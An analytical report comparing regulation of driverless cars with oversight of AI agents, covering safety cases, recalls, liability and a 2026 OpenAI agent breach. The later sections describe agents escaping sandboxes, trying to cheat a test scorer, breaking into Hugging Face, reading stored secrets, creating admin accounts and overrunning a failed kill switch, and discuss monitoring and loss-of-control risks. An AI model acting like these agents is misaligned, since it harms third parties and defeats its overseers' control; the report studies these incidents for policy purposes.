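The draft global regulation contains almost no numerical tests that a car could pass or fail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but finds no quantitative performance standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the benchmark as a "competent and careful human driver". A proposed amendment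 summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply that benchmark, without presuming that any one method is better, so one company could compare its cars with a simulated driver who is always attentive and another could use crash records that exclude drunk drivers.

Leaving out the numbers is defensible, since no company could prove a death rate before release, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever reviews the safety case. A safety case written for Waymo's San Francisco service a month before the blackout could have claimed that the cars handle dark signals safely and that remote helpers respond quickly to their requests. Evidence from ordinary days might have supported both claims. The reviewer would have needed to ask how many requests arrive when a third of the city loses power at once.

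Officials are still working on some of these gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of UN working papers from autumn 2026, one British paper lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment method, and another suggests new requirements for how a car behaves when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Japan has asked how the rules should treat end-to-end models, whose decisions investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain after a crash.

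Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to writing net risk into law. Ministers must write its safety principles so that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and so that Britain's roads are safer with the cars than without them. A car that drives more safely than a careful human but greatly increases traffic could meet the first aim but not the second. The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives. It also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, whereas prosecutors in Cruise's case had to rely on a general law about false records.

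Most of the British scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said that it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, and that companies could run pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Because the Act's standard of a "careful and competent" driver is hard to measure, the content of the safety principles matters more than the wording of the Act.

### Release first, correct later

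An American manufacturer needs no federal approval for a car that meets the existing safety standards. It certifies the car itself, and the government steps in if a defect appears. The standards cover parts such as brakes and lights, but none yet covers how well software drives, so a driverless car with a steering wheel can comply even if it drives badly. Some standards also require equipment meant for human drivers, and a car with no steering wheel can break one by lacking a gear display. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes proposals to stop requiring gear displays and windscreen wipers in vehicles without manual controls.

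NHTSA relies on crash reports to find those defects. Before it made reporting mandatory in 2021, it learned of crashes haphazardly, from the news, the police or companies that volunteered the information. In June 2025 it narrowed the reporting rules to focus on the crashes most likely to need review. From then until the end of the year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADSs, or about 18 a week, and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls across both kinds of system.

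A report does not mean that the software was at fault. Reports also cover only crashes, so a car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes without touching anything does not count. Near misses could give earlier warning of some dangers. In a European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it a useful signal for rear-end crashes, but it would not flag a car that drives into a fire scene while keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

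When an investigation finds a defect, the usual remedy is a recall. The word suggests a trip to the garage, but a robotaxi company owns the cars and can often repair them with a software update overnight. What makes it a recall is the legal duty. The company has to tell NHTSA what the defect is, how many vehicles have it and how it will fix them, and the agency publishes the filing. Whether the fix worked is a separate matter:

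share of the danger left = 1 − (share of cars repaired × share of failures the repair prevents)

A recall's official completion rate measures how many vehicles received the fix, regardless of how well the fix works. Suppose a carmaker recalls cars to replace a bolt that always fails, and 70 per cent of owners bring their cars in. The recall is 70 per cent complete, and 30 per cent of the danger remains. If a robotaxi company updates the software in every car by morning, but the update prevents only 70 per cent of the failures, 30 per cent of the danger also remains, yet the recall is officially 100 per cent complete.

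Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a recall. For software recalls, regulators should track how often the failure recurs per mile after the update, because the number of updated cars is a poor measure of whether the update worked. NHTSA can open another inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, but by then the updated cars have been back on the road for weeks or months.

NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADSs on 10 March 2026 and expects them to become binding standards. That is probably years away, because an objective test is difficult to write and the agency is still working out how to measure driving at all. In a report to Congress in March, NHTSA (2026) described research on simulation, independent trip recorders and tests that mix virtual objects with real ones.

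The UN rules will not fill the gap soon, although the United States voted for them. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that a country that belongs to the 1998 agreement behind the regulation is expected to start its own adoption process or explain in writing why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules, but that the text may influence what American regulators accept as credible evidence.

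### Permission that widens in steps

NHTSA has moved to a staged system for vehicles that need federal permission. A company whose car does not meet an existing standard, typically because it has no manual controls, can apply for an exemption to sell it or use it commercially. The agency used to set one fixed list of conditions for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025, it has planned to attach to each exemption an "operational authorization" that covers only what the car can do now, such as driving slowly in one district. The company can later ask to expand the authorization, and the agency can change the terms quickly as the technology develops or safety problems appear.

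Deploying cars in stages reduces the harm that a hidden fault can do. Suppose a fault injures one person every million miles, and a company needs 30 days after the first injury to find and repair it. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take about 50 days to reveal the fault, and 0.6 more injuries would be expected before the repair. A fleet of 3,000 would reveal it within two days, but 18 more injuries would be expected before the repair. Staging also limits how many cars can stop at once in a blackout. However, a company learns slowly from a small fleet and, if the cars are safer than human drivers, a small fleet prevents fewer crashes in the meantime.

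Some problems appear only in a large fleet, as Waymo's backlog of remote confirmations did. Success with 100 cars is weak evidence that the fallback will work for 3,000, so a regulator should check it again at the new size each time the fleet grows.

Only some robotaxis need a federal exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds cars with no steering wheel and operates them under a related exemption for demonstrations. A company that fits its software to an ordinary car needs no exemption, so NHTSA has no authorisation to widen or withdraw. That leaves control of staged deployment to states such as California, whose DMV can limit a fleet's size and area. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 aims to replace the separate state rules with a federal framework. If it removed the states' power to limit fleets without setting a federal limit, no regulator would control the staged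 deployment of the most common kind of robotaxi.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wanted stricter conditions for expansion. He had come into office promoting Waymo, but after the Fourth of July gridlock he wrote to California's transportation secretary with the demand "Prove it before you deploy it." As News Anyway reports, companies would have to show that they can:

- quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes
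- reroute their cars during emergencies
- share live operating data with local agencies
- withstand major surges in traffic and demand, as shown by testing.

All four concern what happens when many cars are in trouble at the same time, which crash rates and crash reports do not show. Most could become measurable tests. An examiner could disable ten cars at places the company does not know in advance and measure how long its crews take to remove them. An examiner could not assemble a crowd of 100,000 at the waterfront, but could replay requests for help at the rate they came in during the December blackout and measure how long the helpers take to answer.

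Lurie asked for proof that robotaxis can handle disruptions before companies deploy them at scale. Requiring proof for every possible disruption before any deployment would keep all robotaxis off the road, because some disruptions will always be untested. His narrower demand fits a staged system well, provided the state says in advance what counts as passing. Waymo replied that its cars had successfully served some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games. This is relevant evidence, but a company can plan for a scheduled match far more easily than for a power cut. Lurie had to write to the state because he has little legal authority over the cars himself.

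### A crash nobody foresaw

Whatever the approval system, some accidents will involve situations that nobody put in the safety case. Suppose a glazier carries a large mirror across a city street. The mirror reflects an empty road into a driverless taxi's cameras and deflects its laser beams, and the taxi hits him at 20 mph. His medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $500,000. No engineer at the company had thought of this situation.

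Smith explains that a court judges the manufacturer's conduct in a negligence claim and the product's performance in a strict product liability claim. A careful company can sometimes make a dangerous product, so the glazier might lose in negligence but win under strict liability.

American judges sometimes assess carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if

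B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the chance of the accident without it, and L is the loss. Suppose a software check that slows the car when its sensors disagree would have cost $400,000 a year. If the company should have expected two such accidents a year across its fleet, the expected loss was $1 million, and leaving out the check was careless. If it could reasonably have expected one in 50 years, the expected loss was $10,000 a year, and the claim probably fails.

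Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes it. An engineer should expect reflections from shop windows, wet roads and polished tankers to confuse sensors, even if hardly anyone would predict a glazier carrying a mirror. Courts generally require the type of harm to have been foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. The defence that nobody foresaw the accident is therefore weaker than it sounds, and it is very unlikely to succeed once a similar accident has happened.

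He can also bring a product liability claim, though the rules differ among American states. In many, he has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which repeats much of the negligence argument. California also allows a claim that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors may well expect a car to stop for a man whose boots are visible under the mirror, but a judge can stop them from applying that test if the design is too technical for ordinary consumers to know what to expect. A company that runs its own taxis may also argue that it never sold the car.

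Insurance can compensate victims without first settling who was at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, the car's registered keeper is liable even when not at fault, up to a total of €10 million for deaths and injuries caused while the car was driving autonomously.

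| Route to payment | What the glazier has to show | Does it matter that nobody foresaw the mirror? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Yes, unless it should have expected reflective objects |
| Product liability, alternative design | A reasonable design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Often |
| Product liability, consumer expectations | The car was less safe than an ordinary person expects | Very little |
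| British insurance rule | The car caused the accident while driving itself | No |

An insurer can set premiums for a fleet without foreseeing each kind of accident. If the fleet produces about 40 injury claims a year, costing $100,000 on average, the insurer needs about $4 million a year plus its own costs. Insurance therefore works well for many kinds of rare, unrelated accidents, but much less well for correlated failures, because a faulty update could produce ten years' worth of claims in one night.

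### Relying on the courts

Templeton would rely on liability more than on approval in advance. Under the self-certification he favours, a company declares that it has tested its car and that the car meets the listed requirements. If the car hurts someone, the company is still liable, and if the declaration was false, it may lose its whole business. He doubts governments could do better by examining the cars, since even the developers were unsure how to test safety and no outside body could recertify every new version of the software.

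Templeton also worries that politicians will be reluctant to lift a ban, because they will be blamed for anyone the cars then kill but not, if they keep it, for the people the cars would have saved. He thinks regulation should usually follow experience, as it did with airbags and anti-lock brakes, which carmakers sold for years before regulators required them.

This was a strong case when he made it, because test cars had driven about a million miles without hurting anyone. Templeton, who discloses that Google's car team has been a client, also assumed that developers would reprogram a car after any mistake so that it wouldn't repeat it. Waymo's record with roadworks contradicts that assumption. He compares the cars with drunk drivers, whom the law punishes after the fact without requiring every car to test its driver's breath. But drunk-driving crashes kill more than 10,000 Americans a year,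 so the comparison is weak support for waiting until harm occurs.

His own main worry is that liability could be too strong. If the cars had 90 per cent fewer accidents but juries awarded 20 times as much for each, the total cost would double, and nobody could afford to insure the safer cars. With the 92 per cent reduction in bodily-injury claims found for Waymo, the average claim could cost about 12 times as much as a human driver's before the total rose. That is a wide margin, but a few enormous verdicts could push a small fleet's average beyond it.

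Liability may be too weak a deterrent for small companies. A start-up with $5 million that causes $50 million of harm can pay only a tenth, so it has less reason to be careful. Templeton accepts that small inventors have little to lose, but would still regulate them lightly because they produce new ideas and put few cars on the road. Smith suggested that regulators might ask for evidence of engineering competence, a safety record and enough money to pay claims before a company tests or sells its cars. He recognised that this could shut out start-ups. Compulsory insurance would be a reasonable compromise, because a small company could still enter the market if it persuaded an insurer that its cars were safe.

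### Harm the courts miss

A common objection to liability is that money does not bring anyone back. Its defenders can reply that liability is meant to make companies careful before anyone is harmed, and that a ban that delays a safer car also leads to deaths. This reply works only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause, and for several reasons they often won't.

Proving a fault in software is expensive. If the glazier's lawyers had to spend $300,000 on engineers to analyse the company's code, his $500,000 claim would barely be worth bringing, and a $30,000 claim for a broken wrist would not be worth bringing at all. End-to-end models make faults even harder to prove, because even the developer may not know why the car failed to stop. The recorders required by the UN rules should help, as they store data in standard formats. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products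 sold after 9 December 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Britain's insurance rule shifts the expense to an insurer, which can afford one investigation if it expects many similar claims.

Liability for delay is harder to establish. Suppose a blocked ambulance reduces a patient's chance of survival from 40 to 20 per cent, and the patient dies. Under the traditional rule, the family must show that the delay probably caused the death. The family cannot show this, because the patient would probably have died anyway. But if this happened to 100 patients, about 20 would die because of the delay, and the company might not have to pay for any of those deaths. Some American states allow claims for a lost chance of survival, mostly against doctors.

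When a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, according to SFMTA. If those don't work, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, a firefighter may have to drive it away. The department received 801 calls in the 24 hours around the blackout, 58 per cent more than its daily average, so it had few people to spare. American courts often refuse to let a city recover the ordinary cost of its emergency services unless a statute allows it. Fees and penalties set by law are a better tool than lawsuits because the city doesn't have to prove what the firefighters would otherwise have done.

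Courts, insurers and regulators also need to know what happened in an incident. The California Public Utilities Commission has Waymo's detailed records of the blackout stops, but San Francisco can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since detailed logs could help competitors, and Waymo says that evaluating the stops takes expert manual review. But a table of times and places would reveal very little about the software, and anyone passing a stopped car can already see it.

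SFMTA has proposed that experts from the city and the companies review the records together, and that the commission decide in advance which kinds of data are public. It wants this settled early because ride-hailing companies have fought over similar data for more than a decade. The agency has also found that companies cooperate best with cities while a permit decision is pending. If California required companies to release these figures before each fleet expansion, Waymo would have a reason to cooperate whenever it wanted to add cars.

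## Software agents that act on their own

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks, with tools such as a web browser and often network access. An AI company can start as many agents as its computers can run, whereas a robotaxi company needs a permit to put cars on California's streets. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on its own computers to test their hacking skills. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

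The case for deploying imperfect agents uses the same four premises as the case for driverless cars, but the evidence for each is different. Waiting for better driverless cars can lead to more deaths, because human drivers kill people. Agents mostly write software, search records and do office work, and few people die because a human did those jobs. Delaying agents means losing money, convenience and some security, since agents can find weaknesses in software before criminals do. Nobody has a human benchmark for agents like the one for Waymo's injury crashes, so nobody can calculate the agents' net risk.

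The premise that nobody can build or prove a perfect system is, if anything, stronger for agents. OpenAI's technical report on the breach concludes that nobody should assume any single security control is fully robust. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A carmaker can crash a prototype on a closed course without endangering the public, but agents could get out of OpenAI's test environment.

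That leaves fallbacks and rules to do most of the work.

### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want society to put most of its defences outside the AI model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, giving people time to adapt. They doubt that developers can make a model nobody can misuse, because the harm in an action often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't reveal whether the email is marketing or an attempt to steal passwords. A mail filter or a browser that blocks fake websites has a better chance of stopping the theft. They would guard similarly against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, with limited access, secure infrastructure and human control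 over important decisions.

OpenAI has some evidence for this. After the July breach, it measured how often a model in a hacking test tried to compromise the computers it was running on. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. But if customers run 1,000 times as many tasks as the company's testers, there will still be ten times as many incidents at a rate 100 times lower.

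This approach is called resilience, the capacity to deal with harm whatever its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. It led to new curbs that did not require improving the trading programs themselves, such as circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far too fast.

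*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes resilience as a society's ability to keep repeating a cycle of identifying a risk, comparing possible responses, and then carrying out the best ones and measuring whether they worked. A hospital might learn that agents can exploit old passwords, cancel the ones it no longer needs, and check whether break-ins fall. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's ability to cope before a shock arrives. Without such a measure, a government that has had no disasters cannot tell whether it is resilient or has just been lucky.

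The cycle works only if the hospital completes it faster than the threat changes. If that takes a year and attackers get a better tool every four months, the hospital will always be defending itself against old tools. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write that organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold attackers back, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

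They would still rather pay for those defences than restrict models, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. How much a few months' delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. A six-month restriction could prevent many break-ins if hospitals can fix their worst weaknesses in four months, but it mostly postpones them if the repairs take two years.

### When nobody gets a second try

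Resilience depends on people still being able to respond after something goes wrong. Cars usually injure people one crash at a time, and the company can repair the software between crashes. Critics worry that an advanced agent could cause a failure that nobody can repair, for example by helping to release a pathogen or by taking control of the systems people would use to stop the agent. A fallback would then come too late, however well people had rehearsed it. Even if staff had easily repaired 999 incidents, that would be weak evidence that they could repair the thousandth, just as minor crashes may be weak evidence about rare fatal ones.

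Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help settle whether it is. They consider any current estimate of its probability a guess. They also expect a dangerous system to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with an important one. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

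This answer relies on people controlling what the system can reach and on early failures resembling later ones. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It still says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a dangerous technology makes strong defences more urgent.

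Narayanan and Kapoor object that prevention can fail all at once. If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, many products will depend on the same one, and a single flaw will expose them all. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leaked model or a cheaper way to train one could also suddenly undo years of restriction. This is a strong argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against a temporary restriction that gives defenders time, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept might help.

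Both sides can support early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree about measures that would help if one view of AI is right but do damage if the other is. The clearest case is releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but once thousands of people have copied a model, its release can't be reversed.

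### What a fallback can undo

When an agent goes wrong, the people responsible can halt it, withdraw its access, undo its changes and tell those affected. Roughly,

harm that remains = r × t × (1 − u)

where r is the harm done per hour, t is the number of hours until someone stops it, and u is the share that people can reverse afterwards.

Suppose an online shop's agent updates a file of 5,000 prices and gets 50 wrong. The shop takes 20 orders an hour, and one order in 100 includes a wrong price. A clerk notices after three hours, halts the agent and restores the previous file. By then the shop has taken 60 orders, and on average fewer than one is wrong. If nobody notices for a week, about 34 are wrong, and the shop can refund them. Since u is close to 1, a late response does little harm.

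Now suppose a clinic's agent asks for technical help on a public website and includes the password to a database of 100,000 patient records. A stranger finds it at once and copies 1,000 records a minute. If the clinic cancels the password after 15 minutes, the stranger has 15,000 records, and after 100 minutes the stranger has them all. Changing the password can't make the copied records private again, so u is zero and the outcome depends entirely on t.

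| Fallback | Wrongly edited file | Published password |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | Prevents more wrong edits | Prevents more posts, but the password stays public |
| Withdraw access | Prevents more wrong edits even if the agent keeps running | Stops the copying once the clinic cancels the password |
| Undo changes | Restores the correct prices | Removes the post, but not the copied records |
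| Tell those affected | Lets customers claim refunds | Lets patients watch for fraud and blackmail |

A safeguard against an irreversible action has to work before the agent acts. The clinic could keep the password away from the agent or require a person to approve every public post. Approval slows the agent down, and someone who has approved 500 harmless posts may not read the next one carefully. The clinic could require approval only for actions it cannot undo, but its software would have to recognise them, and a post with a password in it looks much like any other post. Like a car's fallback, an agent's fallback depends on something detecting the problem first.

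### Fewer limits than a car

Waymo's cars drive in mapped cities, but an agent with open network access has no comparable operational design domain because it can try to reach almost any computer on the internet. Developers create a boundary with a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted connections. Unlike a car, which cannot redraw its own map, an agent that can write code can probe its sandbox for gaps.

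Agents also have no equivalent of a traffic code. Many countries prohibit unauthorised access to computers, but each website adds its own terms, and it isn't always obvious what counts as permission. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords and got round paywalls. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* reports that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, found agents misusing American government websites and sometimes breaking the sites' explicit rules. Transluce could not trace all of this activity to OpenAI.

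Copies of an agent share the same faults, as the cars in a fleet do. Agents can also pass a fault on to each other, whereas a Waymo that drives into roadworks does not direct other Waymos there. In July, one agent found 14 valid sets of Hugging Face login details and posted them where other agents could use them, and another assigned work to hundreds of agents.

Software agents are, at least, usually easier to stop than driverless cars. A halted agent does not block an ambulance, as a stopped car can, and a company with a working off switch can halt every copy at once. A sudden halt can leave a job half finished, for instance with money taken from one account and not yet paid into another, but programmers have long known how to reverse incomplete transactions.

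### The July breach

OpenAI's report gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from a restricted environment. A team at OpenAI notices some forbidden activity around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline and cancel the agents' access |
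| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts shutting the test down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

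Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Within hours they had a method that would have worked, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

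These agents were both ineffective and dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that agents trained to pursue a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

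The breach also counts against the claim, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Nobody had decided it was reliable enough to have access to Hugging Face.

The evidence on defence favours them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a freely downloadable Chinese model. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, it could not use the leading American models because the Trump administration had made companies limit the models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. The restriction was meant to prevent attacks, but it weakened Hugging Face's defence against this one. Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack, though. Wijk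 and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and they don't know why.

OpenAI's fallbacks were late or too narrow. It could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. It did stop the agents on 5 July and repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the agents escaped again within about a day of the restart. Waymo's recalls over school buses and roadworks failed similarly because the repairs fixed the known faults but left others like them.

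Afterwards OpenAI rebuilt the damaged systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen login details. Neither company could undo the exposure of the private code. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its own role nine days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record.

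OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring knowing what had happened. The outside researchers did not check the claim, because the agreed scope of their work excluded OpenAI's response to the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their findings, though the researchers say they could disclose any important removal. Their work therefore gives some independent support to the account of what the agents did, but not to OpenAI's account of how quickly it reacted.

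The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in the 1980s that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresees. A flawed test, a shared software service and some exposed passwords fit that description. Perrow's theory challenges both sides of this debate, because it suggests that prevention will never be complete, but he also concluded that people should abandon some systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

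### Two pauses and a shelved release

After July, OpenAI adopted a stricter procedure. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The agents sent an average of about 550 messages an hour in July, so they would have sent about 275 more before a pause at the 30-minute limit.

The procedure soon had a real test on 20 September, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Monitoring software detected this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, according to Mediafax, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that the kill switch failed.

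OpenAI then found earlier cases that its monitoring had underrated. It had read some alerts as failed attempts because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, although the agent had contacted an outside service. The company has since added two independent blocks, either of which should close that route. This is better engineering, and it may well work for that route.

On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer. Agents had found keys for developers on a Department of Education site, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being instructed to. None of this appeared to expose private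 information.

A pause prevents new incidents with the paused models, but it does nothing about past incidents that nobody has found yet. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into private files on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later and told the Australian government 30 days after that. The authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data, but if it had, the people affected would have gone 12 weeks without knowing.

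At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

| Case | What limited the harm | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim's own defences, and perhaps runs that ended by themselves | Two days after Hugging Face detected it |
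| Chatbot access in September | OpenAI's staff stopped the run | About two and a half hours |
| Australian portal | Apparently nothing at the time | OpenAI found it after 54 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's tests and its decision not to release | Before release |

The shelved release is the only case in which a safeguard came first. Shelving the release protects customers and anyone their agents might have harmed, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which was attacked during testing.

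### Promises, audits and laws

No legal rule prevented these incidents, and many of the companies' promises are voluntary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's pauses show that a company might pause without such a pledge. But a company that has promised nothing in advance can restart whenever it likes, and outsiders have no agreed standard to cite if they object.

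In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It, too, is voluntary. An Illinois law on audits gives outside checks a legal basis. Auditors could have found the shared software service that OpenAI's agents exploited, or asked why staff let the test continue after the June alert, but they could not have stopped the September run within 30 minutes.

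The European Union has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, have the models evaluated, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. A withdrawal order would have made little difference in July, because the prototype mainly responsible had never been on the market.

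Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the EU. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits to this duty and argues that regulators should interpret it according to its purpose, so that breaches like the one at Hugging Face do not go unreported. Platformer notes that nobody in the United States required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. Aviation and road safety already have independent investigators, without whom the public would know far less about the Tempe crash.

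Rules for agents also have no equivalent to the override that a California firefighter has over a driverless car. Hugging Face could not order the agents to stop, or even tell whose they were. Lawmakers could require companies to label their agents' traffic and answer an emergency line. That would help with agents that stray while using an approved connection, but much less with agents like those in July, which sent some of their traffic through other organisations' systems.

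Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and Condon reports that the head of OpenAI has done so as well. A slower pace would give hospitals and software companies more time to repair weaknesses between one generation of models and the next. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, so the proposal depends on agreement or law. President Trump has agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but he says the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI expects to have to pause training again, and says it will resume when it is confident in its additional safeguards, a judgement it has left to itself.
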